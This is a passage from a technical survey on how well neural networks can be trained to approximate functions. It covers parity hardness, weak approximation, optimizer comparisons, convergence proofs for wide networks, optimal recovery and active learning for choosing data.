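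A computer can represent a signal of that size, but an average over $b$ random examples has a random error of about $G/\sqrt b$, which drops to the size of the signal only when $b$ is about a billion. Nobody averages over that many inputs at each step. With 100 bits, even the exact gradient would contain a signal of only about $10^{-15}G$.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of $d$ input bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable time. They stress that the random choice of subset matters. Learning a single known parity is a different problem, and other researchers have trained a suitable recurrent network to compute the parity of all the bits.

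The theorem doesn't quite prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that one can recover the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The gradient on a single example still depends on that example's label at full strength, and the signal disappears only when gradients are averaged. According to Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Abbe and Sandon prove that networks trained on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, which would include Gaussian elimination. Such a network has to be built for the purpose, though, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary networks.

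More informative labels can also remove the obstacle. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input consists of $k$ small images of a line that slopes up or down, and the target is the parity of the upward and downward slopes. A network trained only on the parity made no progress for larger $k$, even after 20,000 steps. The same kind of network did far better in 2,500 steps when the training also used the slope of each image.

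### Weak approximation and the sawtooth

A similar cancellation affects the sawtooth, which a deep network represents with two units per layer. Cut $[0,1]$ into $2^m$ equal intervals and let $f$ alternate between $1$ and $-1$ on them, as the sawtooth does after rounding to high and low. Let $u$ be any function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. On two neighbouring intervals, the contributions to $\int fu$ cancel except for at most $\Lambda\cdot 2^{-2m}$, and there are $2^{m-1}$ such pairs, so

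$$\Big|\int_0^1 f(x)\,u(x)\,dx\Big|\le\frac{\Lambda}{2^{m+1}} .$$

For $m=102$ the bound is about $10^{-31}\Lambda$. If the derivative of the network's output with respect to each parameter is a reasonably smooth function of $x$, as it is for typical random starting weights and a smooth activation, the gradient hardly depends on $f$, so gradient descent does not move towards the network that represents $f$.

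Malach and colleagues generalize this. They say a network class *weakly approximates* a sequence of increasingly complex targets if it does better than the constant answer zero by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial. Their theorem concerns targets on a cube of fixed dimension. If networks with two hidden layers cannot weakly approximate the targets, even at a width that grows faster than any polynomial, gradient descent on a network of any depth and polynomial size barely reduces the loss in polynomially many steps.

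The proof treats each coordinate of $\nabla g_\theta$ as a function of the input. Near a standard random initialization, this function has a moderate Lipschitz constant, so a shallow network can approximate it. If the target were noticeably correlated with this function, it would also be correlated with the shallow network, which would then weakly approximate the target. The correlation must therefore be tiny, so the parameters hardly move and stay in the region where the argument applies.

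Gradient descent can't learn the rounded sawtooth, even on an architecture that represents it exactly, because shallow networks can't weakly approximate it. Depth therefore makes the function from Telgarsky's theorem much easier to represent but doesn't help this kind of training find it. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length doesn't help in practice, because the gradient is so small that rounding errors are much larger than it.

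The theorem assumes exact gradients and a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU, although Malach and colleagues expect that it could be extended. Depth can still be useful in many ways under the theorem. A shallow network that is right 51% of the time weakly approximates the target, and the theorem does not rule out a deep network reaching 99%. Shallower networks also seem able to weakly approximate the functions that separate networks differing by a single layer, and Malach and colleagues leave open whether training can learn these functions to high accuracy.

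They also prove an equivalence for *statistical query* algorithms, which can query averages over the data, up to a small error, but have no access to individual examples. Such an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of targets to slightly better than chance if and only if some polynomial-size list of fixed features, combined linearly, weakly approximates the class. Parities don't meet this condition because, by Bessel's inequality, no single feature can correlate with more than a few of them.

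### How many linear pieces trained networks have

The fast approximation of $x^2$ by deep networks uses the sawtooth as a component, but $x^2$ is easy to approximate roughly without it, so we can't infer from the theorem whether training finds the fast construction. Counts of linear pieces give some indication. The maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that at random initialization the average number along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the total number of units. They also counted the pieces during training and found the number still far below the maximum.

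*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, a second paper from the same year, extends the bound to whole regions of input space. Up to constants, the average number of patterns of active and inactive units is at most the number of units raised to the power $d$, regardless of depth. In the paper's experiments, the number of patterns stayed near this level throughout training, even on tasks where the network had to memorize its data and more linear pieces would have been useful.

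The squaring network, with ten layers of three units, approximates $x^2$ with 1,024 segments and a uniform error of $2.4\times10^{-7}$. If a trained network with the same 30 units has about 30 segments, its error is at least $1/(8\cdot30^2)$, or about 0.00014, which is nearly 600 times as large. A network with a single hidden layer can also easily produce 30 segments. This does not prove that training can never find the squaring network, but training would have to move far from its starting point to do so.

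### When no efficient method can succeed

Gaussian elimination solves the parity problem, so the failure there is specific to gradient methods. For some network classes, complexity theory suggests that every efficient method fails. These hardness results are of two kinds, which differ in what the learner must do.

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, show that for a network with two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit, deciding whether some choice of weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete. The result assumes that the learner must find weights for that same small network, and using a larger network can avoid this requirement.

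A standard example is a target function of bits that is true when at least one of three conditions holds, where each condition requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0. A network with three hidden threshold units can represent this target, but Pitt and Valiant (1988) showed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that fitting three such conditions to data is NP-hard. Multiplying out the formula turns it into a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins three requirements on single bits by "or". With 30 bits there are at most $60^3=216{,}000$ possible clauses, so we can give a wider network one hidden unit for each. Finding a fit is then easy, because we can start with all the clauses and delete any that some positive example violates. This never deletes a clause of the target, so the remaining clauses fit all the data. The wider network does need more data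 than the smaller one.

Cryptographic hardness results rule out this workaround. Suppose a small network can compute the decryption function of a public-key cryptosystem. Anyone can encrypt random bits with the public key to produce as many labelled examples as they like, with the ciphertext as input and the original bit as label. A learner that predicted new labels noticeably better than chance would break the system, whether its predictor was a small network, a huge one or something else.

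Klivans and Sherstov (2006) do this in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*. They assume that no efficient algorithm solves certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. They conclude that, for any fixed $c>0$, no efficient algorithm learns the conjunction of $d^{\,c}$ threshold units on $d$ inputs, which is a network with one hidden layer. The assumption is widely believed but unproved, and the result concerns the worst distribution of inputs.

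Learning can be hard even when the inputs follow a natural distribution. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove cryptographic hardness for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. The hard cases still use specially constructed weights, so these theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every small network but don't show that the targets people care about are hard to learn.

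### Adcock and Dexter's experiments

Smooth functions are a fairer test, since approximation theory gives such strong guarantees for them. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, compared trained ReLU networks with a polynomial method on the same data. They sampled up to about a thousand random points from the cube $(-1,1)^d$, repeated each experiment 20 times with fresh points, and measured the root-mean-square error relative to the size of the target. In eight dimensions they tested the result at 1.86 million points.

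The networks had up to 20 hidden layers of 800 units. Adcock and Dexter trained them with Adam, a version of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. On a test problem with ten layers of 100 units, all 20 Adam runs reached the required loss of $5\times10^{-7}$ within 14,000 passes over the data, while plain stochastic gradient descent never reached it in 50,000.

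The competing method, *compressed sensing*, looks for a combination of about 3,000 Legendre polynomials that matches the data while keeping the total size of the coefficients small, which favours combinations with few terms. One version penalizes more complicated polynomials more heavily. The targets and results were as follows.

| Target | $d$ | Trained networks | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
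| $\log(\sin 10x+2)+\sin x$ | 1 | the larger ones are competitive | competitive |
| $\log(\sin 100x+2)+\sin 10x$ | 1 | the best matches the weighted version at about 700 points | slower than for the first target |
| $\exp\big(-(\cos x_1+\dots+\cos x_8)/64\big)$ | 8 | at most three digits | nearly eight digits |
| $\Big(\prod_{k=1}^4(1+4^kx_k^2)\big/\prod_{k=5}^8(100+5x_k)\Big)^{1/8}$ | 8 | error about 0.004 | error about 0.02 |
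| 1 if $x_1+\dots+x_d\ge0$, otherwise 0 | 1, 2, 4 | at most two digits | does not converge for $d=2$ or $4$ |

On the third target, which is extremely smooth, the standard networks came nowhere near the polynomial method's convergence rate, although theory guarantees that networks as accurate as the polynomials exist. Adcock and Dexter even prove that a suitable architecture and loss would achieve that rate, by building the polynomials into fixed layers and training only the output weights. The standard networks were more accurate than the polynomials on the rougher fourth target and much more accurate on the jump, so they work at least to some extent on very different functions.

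Two features of the comparison exaggerate the gap. Most of the network runs used single precision and stopped when the loss reached $5\times10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a typical residual of 0.0007 at the data points. The third target has values near 0.9, so this stopping rule allows at most about three digits of accuracy. Compressed sensing ran in double precision, and Adcock and Dexter set its tolerance using the target's true coefficients, which are unknown in applications.

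The gap remains without these advantages. Adcock and Dexter also ran some of the tests in double precision, down to a loss of $5\times10^{-16}$, and report that they still typically could not get beyond four digits. A network that reaches such a loss fits its data almost perfectly, so its error lies between the data points. Some large networks reached the required loss but had sharp spikes between the data points.

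The size of the weights explains more in the case of the jump. A network with five nonzero weights can approximate the jump by a steep ramp, but a relative error of 0.001 requires a weight of about 300,000. Adcock and Dexter started from weights near zero and steadily lowered the step size from 0.001. With one step per pass over the data, a single weight can change by only about 7 during such a run. Training therefore cannot reach the simple network that the approximation theorem provides, although a network with several layers can produce a steep slope by multiplying moderate weights.

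### Better optimizers

The problem with large weights arises even for the function $y=x$. One tanh unit can approximate it as closely as we like by $\frac1w\tanh(wx)$ with small $w$, and the error on $[-1,1]$ is about $w^2/3$. An error of $10^{-6}$ therefore requires an inner weight of 0.0017 and an outer weight of 577. Good settings lie in a narrow curved valley where the product of the two weights is close to 1. At these weights, changing the inner weight by 0.00001 changes the slope of the output by 0.6%. Gradient descent must take tiny steps to stay in the valley, while the loss hardly falls along it.

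*DeePoly* (2025) measures the consequence by training one tanh unit to fit $y=x$ in single precision. The mean absolute error was 0.016 with Adam and 0.00034 with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients. Adding units or layers made little difference, and double precision gave about one more digit of accuracy.

Bad conditioning of this kind can occur even when the loss is convex. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study a linear layer trained to compute the changes of slope of a piecewise linear curve from its values at $q$ points. A simple matrix of second differences solves the problem exactly, and the loss is convex, so it has no false minima. Yet gradient descent needs at least on the order of $q^{3.5}$ steps, which is ten million for $q=100$ if we take the constant as 1. They report that rescaling the problem to even out the curvature speeds up training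 by orders of magnitude.

Recent work on function approximation has therefore turned to methods that use curvature. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) trains a 960-parameter model with different optimizers, from the same starting point, on 5,000 values of a physics formula. L-BFGS does much better than Adam, and a Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses the derivatives of the individual residuals, is faster still. *Expansive Natural Neural Gradient Flows for Energy Minimization* (2025) finds that natural gradient steps, which take account of how the parameters change the output function, converge faster than Adam on rapidly oscillating targets for the deeper networks it tests. For networks trained to satisfy differential equations, *PINNeval* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a self-scaled Broyden method reached errors several orders of magnitude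 below those of Adam and L-BFGS.

So part of the gap in 2020 came from the optimizer. *SUPN* (Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues, 2025), the closest later counterpart to Adcock and Dexter's study, shows most clearly how much of the gap remains. It compared polynomial projection with more than 16,000 models trained first with Adam and then with up to 1,000 steps of a Newton method. The one-dimensional tests used 2,000 well-placed, noiseless data points and networks with at most 2,000 parameters.

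On smooth targets such as Runge's function, the polynomials still did better than the networks once they had enough parameters. On $|x|^{1/2}$, whose slope is infinite at one point, tanh networks did better than polynomials. The pattern from 2020 therefore still appears with a much stronger optimizer, although the networks and targets differ.

Morrow and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they describe them as free of error from stopping training too soon. Their architecture, the SUPN, puts an adjustable polynomial inside each tanh unit, and they prove that a single unit can come as close as we like to the best polynomial of the same degree. On Runge's function, the error of the best polynomial falls exponentially with the degree, but the error of the trained SUPNs fell only as a power of the number of parameters. If the degree grew along with the number of parameters, much better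 parameter values existed and training didn't find them.

### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

There are also proofs that gradient descent succeeds. Write $r_i=g_\theta(x_i)-y_i$ for the residual at data point $i$. If the steps are very small, so that the parameters move continuously down the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=-\frac2N\sum_{j=1}^N K_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla g_\theta(x_i)\cdot\nabla g_\theta(x_j).$$

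If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $K$ stays above some $\lambda>0$, the loss falls to zero at least as fast as $e^{-4\lambda t/N}$, even though it is nonconvex. One must then show that this eigenvalue bound holds while the parameters change.

Making the network very wide achieves this. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named $K$ in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and showed that it stays at its initial value in the limit of infinite width, if the weights are suitably scaled. With many units, each weight needs to move only slightly to change the output by a fixed amount.

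Du, Zhai and colleagues (2019) prove a version for finite networks in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They assume one hidden layer of ReLU units with random starting weights, and $N$ data points whose inputs have length 1, with no two parallel. Gradient descent then drives the loss to zero with high probability if the width is at least of order $N^6/\lambda_0^4$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix for infinite width. Since $\lambda_0$ is at most $1/2$, this bound requires over a billion units for twenty data points if we take the constant as 1. Later proofs lowered the power of $N$ considerably, but they still rely on far more parameters than data points.

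These theorems explain why training so often reaches zero loss. Their proofs rely on the network staying close to its starting point, where it behaves like a fixed set of features with adjustable coefficients. Zhao cautions that such a theorem may explain convergence at large width without explaining how networks learn features.

The parity problem shows that such a guarantee does not extend to new inputs. With 40 examples and enough units, gradient descent fits every label. But if $K$ stays fixed, the trained network is its initial function plus a combination of 40 functions, one for each data point, none of which depends on the hidden subset. By Bessel's inequality again, the best such combination captures on average at most $41/2^{30}$ of the target's mean square, or about 0.000004%. The network's predictions at new inputs are therefore essentially guesses, although Gaussian elimination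 recovers the subset from the same 40 examples.

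## Choosing the data: the experimental design question

In the parity problem, 40 random examples determined the target, and only training failed. Now suppose training is no obstacle. We can choose $N$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, observe $f$ at them without noise, and apply any rule to the results, however long it takes to compute. How much error remains?

### Optimal recovery

Let $K$ be the target class and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ the observed values. All we know about $f$ is that it belongs to

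$$K_y=\{u\in K:\ u(x_i)=y_i\ \text{for all } i\}.$$

Any function in this set could be the target. If we answer with $g$, our largest possible error is the distance from $g$ to the farthest member of $K_y$. We minimise that distance by answering with the *Chebyshev centre*, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains $K_y$. (A ball of radius $r$ around $c$ consists of all functions within distance $r$ of $c$.) No rule can guarantee an error below this ball's radius. This theory is called *optimal recovery*. *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023) describes it as "a nonstatistical learning theory", since it needs no distribution of inputs and no noise.

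The centre is easy to find for functions with Lipschitz constant 2 on $[0,1]$. Suppose the observed values at $0$, $1/2$ and $1$ are $0$, $1/4$ and $1$. Since $f$ can change by at most $1/2$ over a distance of $1/4$, the first value implies that $f(1/4)$ is at most $0+1/2=1/2$, and the second implies that it is at least $1/4-1/2=-1/4$. The best estimate at $x=1/4$ is the midpoint, $1/8$, with an error of at most $3/8$. Doing this at every $x$ gives a piecewise linear function, and its guaranteed uniform error is also $3/8$. If all three values had been zero, the guaranteed error would have been $1/2$.

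For most classes the centre is much harder to compute. *On a Gradient Approach to Chebyshev Center Problems with Applications to Function* (2026) develops a gradient method for computing it, and *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026) instead studies rules that come close to the optimal error. A simple fallback is to return any member of $K_y$. As Grohs and colleagues note, this at most doubles the guaranteed error, because that member and the target both lie within $r$ of the centre.

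The factor of two applies to a network with zero loss only if the network also belongs to $K$. Adcock and Dexter found trained networks with sharp spikes between the data points. These networks match smooth data but aren't smooth themselves, so the factor of two doesn't apply to them.

### 33 observations for a bounded second derivative

Now let $K$ be the class from the running example, the functions on $[0,1]$ whose second derivative is at most 2 in absolute value. We observe $f$ at the 33 multiples of $1/32$ and join the values by straight lines. Between neighbouring points $a$ and $b$, the gap between $f$ and its chord is at most $(x-a)(b-x)$. This bound is largest at the midpoint, where it equals $\frac14\cdot\frac1{32^2}=\frac1{4096}$. So the rule guarantees a uniform error of at most $1/4096$ for every $f$ in $K$.

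No other rule can guarantee less from these points. To see this, put a small parabolic arch on each interval, alternately above and below the axis:

$$u(x)=(-1)^j\Big(x-\frac j{32}\Big)\Big(\frac{j+1}{32}-x\Big)\qquad\text{for } \frac j{32}\le x\le\frac{j+1}{32}.$$

Neighbouring arches meet with the same slope, so $u$ has no corners, and its second derivative is $2$ or $-2$ everywhere except at the data points, where it jumps. (To make the second derivative continuous, we can smooth out the jumps and lower the peaks by as little as we like.) Both $u$ and $-u$ are zero at all 33 points, so a rule that uses only these values must give the same answer for both. But the two functions differ by $2/4096$ in the middle of each interval, so the answer is wrong by at least $1/4096$ for one of them. Krieg and Ullrich call such a function a *fooling function*.

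Moving the points slightly inwards, so that the outer two lie about 0.006 from the ends and the others are evenly spaced between them, lowers the guaranteed error to about $1/4203$. For the target error of 0.001 set at the start, 17 evenly spaced observations are enough, since they guarantee $1/1024$. With 16, the guarantee is $1/900$, or about $1/950$ after a similar shift.

The chain of chords through the 33 squares is exactly $p_5$, which the squaring network builds with five compositions and 58 parameters. Quartering the error takes the network only one more composition, but guaranteeing the smaller error from data takes nearly twice as many observations. For the error reached with ten compositions, the guarantee requires 1,025 evenly spaced observations. The number of observations grows faster because they have to narrow down a whole class of functions, while the network only has to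 compute one known function.

The number 33 is therefore the price of covering the class, and $x^2$ by itself costs much less. For any $f$ in $K$,

$$f(0)-2f(\tfrac12)+f(1)=\int_0^1 \min(t,1-t)\,f''(t)\,dt\le 2\cdot\frac14=\frac12 .$$

If the observed values are $0$, $1/4$ and $1$, the left side equals $1/2$, which is possible only if $f''=2$ throughout. The only such function with these values is $x^2$. Three observations therefore determine $x^2$, because it lies at the edge of the class. The Chebyshev centre is then $x^2$, while the chords through the three points differ from it by up to $1/16$.

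An experimenter planning the observations can't count on such luck, so the guarantee has to cover the least informative data. For a class like this one, those data are zeros at every point.

### A step at an unknown threshold

The number of observations needed can also depend on whether we may choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Suppose the target is a step function, equal to 0 below an unknown threshold $t$ in $[0,1]$ and to 1 from $t$ onwards. The only difficulty is choosing which inputs to observe. A single threshold unit represents the target exactly, and training is trivial because any threshold between the largest input observed to give 0 and the smallest observed to give 1 fits the data.

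Locating $t$ within an interval of length 0.001 takes 999 evenly spaced observations, but only ten with bisection. We observe at $1/2$, continue in the left half if the result is 1 and in the right half if it is 0, and repeat. Each observation halves the interval, so after ten its length is $2^{-10}=1/1024$. If we estimate $t$ by the midpoint of the final interval, the error is at most half the interval's length, so an error of at most 0.001 takes 499 evenly spaced observations or 9 with bisection. With $N$ random points, the gap containing $t$ has an average length of about $2/N$, so we'd need about 2,000 points to bring that average down to 0.001.

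The mean-square error under evenly spread inputs equals the distance between the true and estimated thresholds, since the two steps differ by 1 between those thresholds and agree elsewhere. No finite $N$ guarantees a small uniform error, because two steps with different thresholds always differ by 1 somewhere.

Bisection can be slow because each observation has to wait for the previous answer. If we can run several simulations at once, it may be better to work in rounds. Nine evenly spaced points divide an interval into ten parts, so three rounds of nine reach 0.001 with 27 observations.

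### When adaptive choice gains little

Adaptive methods offer no similar saving in the worst case for functions with a bounded second derivative. If every query returns zero, an adaptive method chooses some set of $N$ points. Any $f$ in the class that vanishes at those points leads to the same queries and the same final answer, and so does $-f$. The method's worst error is therefore at least the size of the largest such $f$. A method that fixes those points in advance can achieve a worst error at most twice that of the adaptive method.

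Krieg and Ullrich state the general theorem for target classes that are convex and contain $-f$ whenever they contain $f$. For these classes, choosing the inputs adaptively reduces the best worst-case error by at most a factor of two, and not at all under uniform error. The class of steps meets neither condition, since the average of two different steps isn't a step and neither is the negative of a step.

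The theorem concerns a fixed budget and the worst $f$. An experimenter who knows that $|f''|\le2$ and happens to observe $0$, $1/4$ and $1$ at the first three points can stop there, whereas a fixed plan would require the remaining observations even though they add no information.

Adaptive choice can greatly reduce the error when the symmetry assumption alone is dropped. Krieg and Ullrich give the example of increasing functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ that satisfy $f(y)-f(x)\le|x-y|^{\beta}$ for $x\le y$, with $0<\beta<1$. The best uniform error is of order $N^{-\beta}$ when the points are fixed in advance, but at most of order $(\log N)/N$ when they are chosen adaptively, whatever $\beta$ is. The adaptive method uses bisection to find where $f$ crosses each of a series of evenly spaced heights.

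For $\beta=1/2$ and an error of 0.001, we can use the 499 heights $0.002, 0.004,\dots,0.998$. Eighteen bisections locate the point where $f$ crosses each height to within $2^{-18}$, and $f$ rises by less than 0.002 over that distance. So $f$ rises by at most 0.002 between neighbouring observed inputs, and estimating it by the midpoint of the two observed values gives an error of at most 0.001. This takes fewer than 9,000 observations. Any fixed design needs at least about 125,000, because its inputs must be close enough together everywhere to detect a sudden rise.

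Krieg and Ullrich draw a sensible conclusion from the theorem. If adaptive methods clearly do better in some application, a convex and symmetric class is the wrong description of what one knows there. This bears on networks as well. The functions that one architecture can compute form a symmetric class, but generally not a convex one, so the theorem doesn't rule out large gains when the target is known to be such a function. (It doesn't promise them either, and for some classes defined through networks there are strict limits on what any $N$ points can achieve.)

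### Fixed points for polynomials

Evenly spaced points are close to optimal for functions with a bounded second derivative, but they are a terrible choice for interpolation by polynomials of high degree. Suppose some polynomial of degree 20 comes within $E$ of $f$ on $[-1,1]$, and we interpolate $f$ at 21 points. The uniform error is at most $(1+\Lambda)E$, where $\Lambda$, the *Lebesgue constant*, is the largest factor by which interpolation at these points can magnify the data. $\Lambda$ is about 11,000 for evenly spaced points and about 2.9 for the 21 *Chebyshev points* $\cos\big((2k-1)\pi/42\big)$, $k=1,\dots,21$.

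The Chebyshev points are the horizontal positions of evenly spaced points on a half circle. The last two are 0.022 apart, whereas neighbours in the middle are 0.15 apart. If each observation is wrong by up to 0.001, interpolation at the Chebyshev points magnifies this error to at most 0.003, but with even spacing it can reach 11. This magnification also spoils interpolation on the even grid in Runge's example.

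### Random points

Random points are the usual model for data that nobody chose, and the loss compared with the best points can be small. Krieg and Ullrich work it out for functions with Lipschitz constant 1 on a circle of length 1. For this class, the smallest guaranteed uniform error equals the largest distance from any input to the nearest data point. With even spacing that is $1/(2N)$. With uniformly distributed random points its average is

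$$\frac1{2N}\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\Big),$$

which grows like $(\log N)/(2N)$. For $N=1{,}000$, the error goes from 0.0005 to 0.0037, and it takes about 9,800 random points to get back to 0.0005. The extra points are needed because a few gaps stay empty for a long time. A handful of large gaps hardly matters on average over the inputs, so for the mean absolute error the random design is only about twice as bad.

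If we may choose the distribution, we can do better than uniform sampling. Suppose we fit $f$ by least squares with a combination of $m$ fixed functions, for example the polynomials of degree below $m$. Let $b_1,\dots,b_m$ be an orthonormal basis for these combinations under the input distribution $P$, meaning that each $b_k$ has mean square 1 and different ones are uncorrelated. The *Christoffel density*

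$$\rho(x)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m b_k(x)^2$$

measures how large a combination with mean square 1 can be at $x$. We draw points with density $\rho$ relative to $P$, so more of them fall where the combinations can be large, and give each squared residual the weight $1/\rho(x_i)$ so that the weighted loss still has the right average.

For polynomials of degree below 20 and uniform $P$ on $[-1,1]$, the density is 20 at the ends and about 0.62 in the middle, so the random points cluster near the ends, much as the Chebyshev points do. According to Krieg and Ullrich, Cohen and Migliorati proved in 2017 that $10m\log(4m)$ such points are enough for an expected squared error of at most five times the smallest possible with these $m$ functions, provided we redraw any sample that makes the least-squares problem badly conditioned. For $m=20$ that is 877 points. In 2024 Dolbeault and Chkifa got the same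 factor with $4(m-1)$ points, or 76, by choosing the distribution of each point based on the earlier ones. The choice depends only on the inputs, not on the observed values. With uniform sampling, Krieg and Ullrich's guarantee for polynomials requires on the order of $m^2\log m$ points.

These bounds hold for each $f$ separately, on average over the random draw of points, which is weaker than having one set of points that works for every $f$ at once. For some very rough classes, the worst-case mean-square error does not shrink however many fixed points we use, because a target can have narrow spikes that miss all of them. The expected error does go to zero if we draw new points for each target.

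### Experimental design for a network

In the least-squares problem, the basis functions are known before the first observation, but a network's features change during training, so the best next input changes too. Cohn (1994), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, adapted classical experimental design theory to this case.

Let $\nabla g_\theta(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, as in the convergence proofs for wide networks, and let $S^2$ be the average squared residual on the data. If the network is nearly linear in its parameters around the current fit, the variance of its prediction at $x$ is approximately

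$$V(x)=\nabla g_\theta(x)^{\!\top}A^{-1}\,\nabla g_\theta(x),\qquad A=\frac1{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla g_\theta(x_i)\,\nabla g_\theta(x_i)^{\!\top}.$$

A new observation at $z$ is then expected to reduce this variance by

$$\frac{\big(\nabla g_\theta(x)^{\!\top}A^{-1}\,\nabla g_\theta(z)\big)^2}{S^2+V(z)} .$$

Cohn averages this reduction over many reference inputs $x$, observes $f$ at the $z$ where the average is largest, retrains the network and repeats. In Cohn's experiments, planning a whole sequence of queries ahead gave no measurable improvement on average over choosing one at a time.

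The formula doesn't contain the value we are about to observe. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the gradients don't depend on $\theta$, and $S^2$ rescales the benefit of every candidate equally, so we could compute the whole design before making any observation. For a network, earlier observations influence the design because they change $\theta$, and with it the gradients.

The criterion can favour a design that gives a much worse fit. Suppose we fit a straight line to $f(x)=x^2$ on $[0,1]$, using $N$ observations with noise of variance $s^2$. Spreading the inputs evenly gives the fitted line an average variance of about $2s^2/N$, while putting half of them at each end gives $\frac43s^2/N$, the smallest possible. But we can't detect the curvature of $f$ from observations at only two points. As $N$ grows, the line fitted to the end points tends to $x$, whose mean-square error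 is $1/30$. This is six times the error of $1/180$ for $x-\frac16$, the limit for evenly spread inputs.

Cohn knowingly leaves out this second source of error, the *bias*, and reports that it became a limiting factor in the experiments. Sung and Niyogi (1994), in *Active Learning for Function Approximation*, include both bias and variance in their criterion and work out the resulting rules for step functions and polynomials. Niyogi (1995), in *Active Learning by Sequential Optimal Recovery*, starts from optimal recovery instead and lets the learner choose its own examples.

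The other difficulty is the amount of computation. For each new example, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan note in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, the method requires inverting a square matrix with one row per parameter and then retraining the network. With a million parameters, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries. They conclude that the method is computationally demanding and only approximate for networks, and turn to simpler models for which the same criterion is accurate and quick to compute. The computation can still be worthwhile if each observation requires a costly experiment.

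According to Cohn, where something like bisection applies, choosing examples actively reduces the number needed for error $\varepsilon$ from the order of $\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ to $\log\frac1\varepsilon$, but the general worst-case bounds are no better than for random examples.

### Cheaper rules for choosing inputs

Later methods mostly replace the full variance calculation with something simpler. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* (2026) compares six rules for choosing training data for networks that model building energy use. Some rules use the geometry of the data, and others use the network's uncertainty or how much a new example would change the network.

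The simplest rule is *greedy sampling*, which takes the input farthest from all inputs observed so far. It needs no network, so we can use it before there are any data to train on. Optimal recovery also justifies it, because for Lipschitz functions the distance to the nearest data point limits the guarantee. If we start at 0 on the interval $[0,1]$, the rule picks 1, then $1/2$, then the quarters, and after 33 observations it has produced the multiples of $1/32$. However, it makes as many observations where $f$ is flat as where $f$ changes quickly. It also needs many observations when there are many input variables, since even a grid with three values for each of ten variables has 59,049 points.

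*CAS4DL* (2022) applies the Christoffel density to networks. A network's output is a linear combination of the units in its last hidden layer, so at any point in training these units serve as the fixed functions of a least-squares problem. The method computes their Christoffel density, draws new inputs from it and trains again, which changes the units and hence the density. The least-squares theorems don't cover this loop, because they assume that the functions stay fixed and that we find the best fit. For networks that replace a differential equation solver, data can also be chosen during training, and *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) studies which simulations to run in that case.

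### Measured gains over random sampling

Recent measurements show gains far smaller than the hundredfold saving for the threshold. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) trains networks to help design the seal that guides a car's window glass. Active choice halves the amount of data the networks need in this task. They reach an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means a mean-square error of 4% of the variance of the target, with 15,000 actively chosen examples or 30,000 random ones, and an $R^2$ of 0.97 with 20,000 or 40,000.

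With more data, the comparison depends on the error measure.

| Training data | $R^2$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| about 76,000 actively chosen examples | 0.9838 | 0.0628 |
| 60,000 random examples | 0.9743 | 0.0503 |
| 886,215 examples | 0.9761 | 0.0598 |

The actively chosen data give a mean-square error 37% lower than the random data, but a mean absolute error 25% higher. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so active choice probably removed some of the worst errors and made typical predictions slightly less accurate. In the last row, using nearly 15 times as many examples as the random design barely raised $R^2$ and made the mean absolute error worse, so a shortage of data no longer limited the network's accuracy. The advantage of the actively chosen set must then come from something else, such as the extra weight it gives to difficult cases or the way training proceeds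 on it.

*An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026) finds that none of its selection rules consistently beat the accuracy of standard training at predicting what an enzyme does, and that random selection was among the best of them. The actively trained networks stopped earlier, after about 70 passes over the data on average instead of 86. The paper suggests that accuracy didn't reliably improve because random samples already cover very diverse inputs well, and because networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly when the inputs have many dimensions. Poor uncertainty estimates affect any rule that queries where the network is least certain. Bisection doesn't have this problem, because the two observations nearest the threshold give the exact interval that can contain it.

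## Why fast approximation does not mean few samples

If all we know about a function $f$ is that networks with $n$ parameters approximate it with an error of $n^{-2}$, about $n$ observations of $f$ may be far from enough to reach the same error. Grohs and colleagues use the term "naive counting argument" for the reasoning that $n$ observations are enough because each one gives an equation for the $n$ unknown parameters. If this reasoning held, the error would fall as fast in the number of observations $N$ as it does in $n$. It does hold for polynomials, trigonometric polynomials and some kernel methods.

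### Where the count is right

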